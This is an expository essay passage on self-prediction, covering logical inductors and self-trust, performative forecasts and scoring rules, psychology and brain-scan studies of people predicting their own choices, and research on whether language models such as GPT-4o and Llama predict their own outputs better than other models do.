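The proof that a logical inductor exists uses Brouwer's theorem, as Simon's did. It maps each list of prices to a new list by adding to each price the number of shares a trader would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. Since the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, the map leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost a dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit.

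The algorithm searches for a list of fractions that comes close enough to this fixed point. On day n, it accepts prices that let the trader gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, so the trader's total gain never reaches $1. This trader combines all the efficient traders, with limited budgets and smaller and smaller stakes. If any of them could make unlimited profits, the combination could too, so the $1 limit means that none of them can.

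This search makes the algorithm extremely slow. Even with 30 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10⁶⁰ possible price lists, and the algorithm has to handle more and more sentences at finer and finer prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also prove that no program can calculate, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price will stay above, say, 99 cents. Such a program would let us solve the halting problem.

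The logical inductor is also much slower than the traders it has to withstand, so it does not contradict the theorem that no predictor in a certain class can do as well as all the others in that class.

### Trusting one's later probabilities

A logical inductor also learns about its own current prices. Suppose each day has a sentence that is true if the price of some other sentence is between 60 and 70 cents that day. The market learns to charge nearly $1 for this sentence when the price is clearly within the range, and almost nothing when it is clearly outside. It remains uncertain only when the price is very close to 60 or 70 cents, and these uncertain zones shrink towards zero width.

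By the *self-trust* theorem, a logical inductor learns to give a sentence a probability of at least about 95% if it is given that its own price for the sentence will be above 95 cents on some later date. This holds even if today's price is low. Today's price also comes to match the average price that the inductor expects later, so it doesn't expect the price to rise on average.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of this work, says that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". This trust has a sensible exception. Suppose a sentence is true only if its own price next week is below 50 cents. Given that the price will be exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false, so the right probability is 0%, not 50%. Given only that the price will be very close to 50 cents, the right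 probability is about 50%. The theorem allows for this by giving partial weight to cases near the threshold instead of using a sharp cutoff.

Löb's theorem limits what PA can prove about its own reliability, but a logical inductor learns to trust its later probabilities without having to prove them reliable. Similarly, if PA is consistent, the inductor becomes nearly certain that no contradiction has a proof of a million symbols or fewer. The same holds for any other computable limit, but it never becomes certain that there is no contradiction at all.

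### Which forecast to make true

The polls and Bob with his coin each have exactly one correct forecast, but some cases have several. Suppose a student's chance of finishing her thesis by June depends on how likely she thinks it is. If her credence is 20% or lower, she hardly tries, and her chance is 5%. If it is 80% or higher, she works hard, and her chance is 95%. Between 20% and 80%, her chance rises evenly from 5% to 95%. The correct credences are then 5%, 50% and 95%.

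She could also end up with a correct credence without looking for one. Suppose she faces many such deadlines and keeps adjusting her credence to match her recent success rate. If she starts at 45%, she will succeed 42.5% of the time, and once she lowers her credence to 42.5%, she will succeed about 39% of the time. Her credence will keep falling until it reaches 5%. If she starts at 55%, it will rise to 95%. Her forecasts will be accurate at either value, and which one she reaches depends only on where she starts.

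Reflective oracles raise the same question. Suppose two agents get a reward if they light lamps of the same colour, red or green. They could both always choose red, both always choose green, or both choose at random, in which case they match only half the time. All three are Nash equilibria, and Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it. So to predict how the agents will play, we need to know which oracle they are using as well as their programs and the rules of the game.

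We might hope that rewarding accuracy would settle which forecast to make. A standard way to reward it is the *Brier score*. If the forecast is p, the penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If the event has a probability q that the forecast can't affect, the average penalty is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

If the forecast doesn't affect q, the forecaster can change only the second part, and does best by setting p equal to q. Scoring rules with this property are called *proper*. But if the forecast affects q, it also affects the first part, which is large when the outcome is uncertain and small when it is nearly certain. The forecaster can then improve its score by making the event easier to predict.

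The student's average penalty is 0.0475 whether she forecasts 5% or 95%, so the score gives her no reason to prefer success. If her chance of finishing when she hardly tries is only 1%, a forecast of 1% has an average penalty of about 0.01. A student who cares only about her score should then stop working and forecast 1%.

A forecast that the forecaster knows is wrong can even get the best score. Suppose warnings of a shortage make people hoard rice, so that if the forecaster publishes a probability p that a shop will run out, the actual chance becomes 0.1 + 0.75p. The only correct forecast is 40%, which has an average penalty of 0.24. If the forecaster publishes 0%, the shop runs out 10% of the time, and the average penalty is 0.10.

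In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this problem is general. When forecasts affect outcomes, the forecast with the best expected score usually isn't what the forecaster believes after publishing it. They showed how to design scoring rules for yes-or-no events whose best forecasts are as close as we like to correct ones, if the forecast's influence is limited, and that this is impossible when there are more than two outcomes.

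A forecaster that ignores its own influence can do better here if it keeps changing its forecast about the rice to match how often the shop has run out. Its forecast will go from 0% to 10%, 17.5% and 23%, and eventually approach 40%. But this method still doesn't tell a forecaster which forecast to choose when several would be correct. The student can choose based on her desire to finish her thesis.

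### Whether a calibrated 50% is knowledge

A forecast of 50% can be perfectly calibrated and still give no information about which of two things an agent will do. When Bob tosses his coin, the correct forecast has an average penalty of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50% from somebody who has never heard of Bob. In the ordinary sense, Bob can't predict what he will do, but the version of the noon program that stores its digit in advance can predict what it will print, with a penalty of 0.

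The person who knows about the coin knows how often people like Bob act, which the ignorant person doesn't. Suppose a caterer invites a thousand such rebels to dinner and shows each of them a forecast of 50% that they will come. If their coin tosses are independent, she can be roughly 95% confident that between about 470 and 530 will come. That is precise enough to order the food, but it doesn't tell her whether Bob in particular will come.

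Whether a better forecast was available depends on where the uncertainty comes from. If Bob's coin is truly random, nobody could have known the result in advance. But the logical inductor is a deterministic program, so somebody with a much faster computer could calculate today's price before the market produces it, and so know whether today's sentence is true. Bob's machine can usually do better than 50% too, because it predicts him with 99% accuracy as long as he doesn't see the forecast.

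## People and language models tested on predicting themselves

Psychologists have often asked people what they would do and then recorded what they did. In *Feeling "holier than thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) investigated whether most people think they are kinder than average because they overrate themselves or because they underrate others. Four studies suggested that people overrate themselves.

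Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives the figures for three experiments of this kind with students:

| Action | Said they would do it | Predicted for others | Did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperate in a game that rewards betrayal | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Vote in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |

The yes-or-no format of the question may explain part of the gap, because a student who thinks she has a 55% chance of buying a daffodil has to answer yes. If the 83% who answered yes each had a chance of just over 50%, and knew it, about 42% of the class would buy one, which is close to the 43% who did.

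This can't explain an experiment in which students named an amount of money. According to Cornell University News Service's *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (2001), students said they would give about half of a $5 fee to charity and that others would give about $1.80. Students who actually had the chance gave $1.53 on average. (The gifts came to $19.89 in total, so there were only about 13 of these students, and the average is very imprecise.)

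It also cannot explain a later study by Emily Balcetis and Dunning, in which students gave the probability that they would help a research assistant who had spilled a box of jigsaw pieces. They put their own chance at about 90%, whether they were alone or in a group of three. For other students, they predicted 72% alone and 50% in a group. When the researchers staged the accident, 50% helped when alone and 23% in a group. The students also overestimated how often others would help, but they were about right about how much being in a group would affect others, and they completely missed its effect on themselves.

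These errors can be explained without the impossibility proofs. The students had enough time and memory, and as far as anyone knows they had no wish to defy their own forecasts. They could have used the better forecast they had already made for everybody else. Epley and Dunning found that when people predict what others will do, they readily use information about how most people behave, but they are unwilling to apply it to themselves.

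### Whether outsiders know more

Dunning reports that over-optimistic students don't know much better than other people whether they in particular will vote. In one of his voting studies, people's predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.51 with their behaviour, compared with 0.48 for predictions by strangers who had five pieces of information about the person's view of the election. Helzer, in *Why and when peer prediction is superior to self-prediction*, likewise found that self-predictions and peer predictions correlate equally with what happens, but that peers are less over-optimistic.

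The five pieces of information were things like how interested the person was in the election, which presumably only she could supply, so the strangers were relying on her self-knowledge. She may still know something special about her chances of voting, but the strangers' success suggests that it fits into five short answers. Roommates and parents predicted how long a student's romance would last more accurately than the student did, much as Lloyd's wife could predict his lunch. Dunning thinks people do have privileged knowledge of their private feelings, such as doubt and anxiety, but this doesn't seem to help them much in predicting what they will do.

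This optimism also varies between cultures. *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* (Balcetis, Dunning and Miller, 2008) reports three studies in which people from individualist cultures overestimated their own generosity, while people from collectivist cultures were generally more accurate. At a summer school on Mallorca, for example, British children gave away far fewer sweets than they had predicted a week earlier, while Spanish children gave away about as many as predicted.

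People can be too pessimistic about how honestly they will act. Urban (2024), in *Published in JESP*, describes two experiments by Simen Bø and Hallgeir Sjåstad, with 1,839 people in Canada and 1,381 in the United States. Some participants did a maths task that allowed cheating, while others predicted how much they would cheat if they did it. Those who did the task cheated much less than the others had predicted for themselves, by about 0.7 standard deviations in both countries. The gap disappeared when the researchers used a different test of honesty.

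The participants also expected other people to cheat much more than they would themselves. Actual cheating was lower than either prediction, so their forecasts for others must have been less accurate than their forecasts for themselves. In both lines of research, people expect better behaviour from themselves than from others. This makes their forecasts for others more accurate when people behave worse than they expect, and less accurate when people behave better. The averages in Dunning's table are therefore weak evidence that outsiders understand us better than we do. The jigsaw experiment is stronger evidence, because people there saw how a situation would change the behaviour of others but not how it would change their own.

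Making a prediction can also change what a person does. In 1980, the psychologist Steven Sherman asked residents of an American town whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting for a cancer charity. About 48% predicted that they would. When the charity later called, 31% of the people who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of those who had not been asked for one. The predictions were still too optimistic, but making them led more people to agree, which made the predictions much more accurate.

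### Forecasting a button press from the brain

Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues (2008) tried to predict people's choices from brain activity before they were aware of having chosen. Fourteen volunteers lay in a scanner and watched a letter that changed every half-second. They pressed a left or right button whenever they felt like it, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they became aware of their decision. A computer predicted the button correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, using activity in two brain regions up to seven seconds before that moment of awareness. *Volition, intentions and free will*, a page by Haynes's laboratory, puts the lead at up to 10 seconds, because the scanner measures blood flow, which lags behind brain activity.

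The volunteers never tried to predict themselves, although the experiment is often described as a machine predicting people's choices before they are aware of them. They had to decide without planning. If someone had asked them ten seconds before a press which button they would choose, they could have picked one then and kept to it.

The accuracy figure also needs careful interpretation. Bode, He and colleagues (2011) repeated the experiment in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, using a more powerful scanner and 12 students, one of whom they excluded. For each five-minute run, they combined all the left presses into one pattern of brain activity and all the right presses into another. A computer classified these patterns as left or right after the session, so it never forecast a single press before it happened.

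Much of the signal in the brain scans may reflect habit. In 2012, Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska gave people a similar task without a scanner and predicted each press from the person's previous ones. Their predictions were about as accurate as those from the brain scans. Someone who tends to switch buttons after pressing left twice is easy to predict, and she could learn to predict herself in the same way.

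Haynes and his colleagues said in a press release carried by Medical Xpress (2008) that it was still unknown whether people could reverse a decision these brain areas had prepared, and they didn't claim to have found the point at which a decision becomes final.

### A game against a predictor

Matthias Schultze-Kraft, Haynes and colleagues took up this question in 2016 using a different signal, the *readiness potential*, a slow change in scalp voltage that starts about a second before a voluntary movement. *Free Will and Neuroscience*, a review of such experiments, describes their game. After a green light came on, the player waited about two seconds and could then press a floor button with one foot at any time. She earned points only if she pressed it before the light turned red.

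In the first phase, the red light came on at random. The researchers used recordings from this phase to train a computer to recognise the player's readiness potential. From then on, the computer turned the light red when it detected that she was about to move. In the last phase, the researchers told her about the computer and asked her to move unpredictably.

The red light shows the player a prediction, and the game rewards the player for making it false. Holton's box always has time to do this, but a person may not. Players could cancel a movement if the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have started. If it turned red later, they moved anyway. A prediction revealed late enough can therefore be correct even when the person wants to defy it. According to *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, which also reports the experiment, this point of no return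 probably varies from one movement to the next, and it may be impossible to tell whether it has passed on a given occasion.

The game doesn't show that people can escape prediction altogether. *There Is No Free Won't*, a 2013 study, found that when people freely decided whether to respond quickly or hold back, their decision depended partly on how prepared their motor system had been just beforehand. A second computer that kept its forecasts secret might therefore learn to predict when a player would obey the red light.

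### Asking a language model about its next word

A language model is a program, such as a chatbot, that learns from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Researchers can run the same model many times from the same starting point, which they can't do with a person. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used this in *Looking Inward* to test whether a model can predict its own answers.

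Suppose a model continues the words "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". Binder and colleagues ask it what the second character of its response would be if it received those words, and the correct answer is "u". They ask about one character because a model asked for the whole response could continue the words as usual without predicting anything. The model must answer without writing out any reasoning first. They also ask whether the model would continue a series with an even number, or choose the more profitable of two business options.

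At first, the models did about as well as someone who always gives the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompts not used in training. The accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

GPT-4o may have improved just by learning from the examples what it usually does, which wouldn't require any special access to itself. So Binder and colleagues trained a different model in the same way, on equally many examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B, a model made by Meta, predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the difference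 can't be due to one of them being better at prediction in general. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more examples didn't close the gap either. An older model, GPT-3.5, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

In another test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself, by training it on 1,000 answers from a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On new prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7% of the time. So the model wasn't only repeating a stored description of its earlier behaviour, though it was still wrong about most of these answers.

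### One pass through the layers

A language model produces each word, or piece of a word, by passing the text through a fixed series of layers. Binder and colleagues suggest that when the model predicts itself, some layers compute the answer it would give, "Fuji", and later ones pick out the "u". They call this *self-simulation*, but they didn't look inside the models to confirm it. Self-simulation doesn't lead to an endless regress, because the model only has to simulate its response to the words about the mountain.

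This would also explain where the models failed. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the tone of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. Writing a 300-word review takes several hundred passes through the layers, but the model has only one pass to predict its tone, so it has too little time, like the noon program. The time hierarchy argument doesn't prove that every such prediction must fail, since a model might have a quick way to tell which films it would praise.

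The models also had no advantage over outsiders in predicting whether they would change an answer after somebody asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Examples of Llama's behaviour were therefore enough to learn this habit.

An outsider with a copy of the model has a much better method than either. She can give the copy the words about the mountain and read its answer. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a practical need to ask the model for a prediction here. "Privileged access" in these experiments therefore means only an advantage over outsiders who have seen the model's behaviour but can't run it.

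The model also makes its prediction in one conversation and gives the actual answer in another, so the prediction can't affect the answer. This removes the obstacle of the counterpredictive device, which would return if the prompt included the prediction and told the model to answer with a different word. Wolpert's theorems don't apply either, because they concern infallible predictors of everything.

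### Similarity or self-knowledge

GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, so Llama might predict itself better than GPT-4o does only because GPT-4o is so different from it. A model more like Llama might predict it nearly as well as Llama predicts itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a similar worry about comparing such different models, and tests models without any extra training. Each model judges, for instance, whether a sentence is grammatical, and the researchers compare its judgments with the probabilities it assigns to sentences. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgments tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

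*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at predicting themselves, and attributes this to the concepts each one has learned. It denies that the results show models are explicitly aware of their own processing. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) think that Binder's result shows privileged access but could come from simulation alone. For them, real introspection also requires the model to represent its own internal states as such. That is a reasonable standard for introspection, but a model can predict itself without meeting it. A diner who imagines reading the menu and notices that she wants the paella has predicted her order, even if she knows nothing about how she chooses.

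Singh and colleagues also show that a test can easily appear to require self-knowledge when it doesn't. In one earlier study, models had to predict how strongly they would hold on to a fact such as "the capital of France is Paris" when the prompt said it was Rome. The researchers calculated the correct answer, one of three categories, from activity inside the model. Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3-27B 48%. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that received only the two names, "France" and "Rome", and it was right 50% of the time for Llama and 57% for Gemma. The classifier may have had an unfair advantage, since it could learn from up to 450 examples and the models had only 30. But it had no access to the models' processing of the prompt, so a high score on this test doesn't show that a model has that access.

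### Results from 2026

Two studies from 2026 used Binder's approach and reached opposite conclusions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asks models to explain their answers and then measures how much each explanation helps other models predict the first model's behavior. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. Some models may have benefited from seeing their own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any, also had an advantage.

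*Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) trains two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how their own and each other's answers would change if the prompt were different. Training greatly improved their predictions, but each model predicted the other's answers as accurately as the other predicted its own. The paper also notes that Binder and colleagues found no privileged access to the effect of hints on a model's answers, while Li and colleagues (2026) did.

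Both models in the August study are much smaller than Llama 70B, so they may lack an ability that larger models have. But Llama 70B also had no advantage in predicting whether a challenge would change its answer, which suggests that the kind of question matters too. The clearest advantage so far is for short answers that a model could work out in a single pass. An outsider can often learn a model's general tendencies equally well from examples.

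*Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026) compares models' descriptions of their general tendencies with their behavior in other contexts. It finds that the descriptions are generic and don't become more accurate as models become more capable. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an October overview, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. A model may be able to give the second letter of its next word yet describe its own habits no better than those of language models in general.
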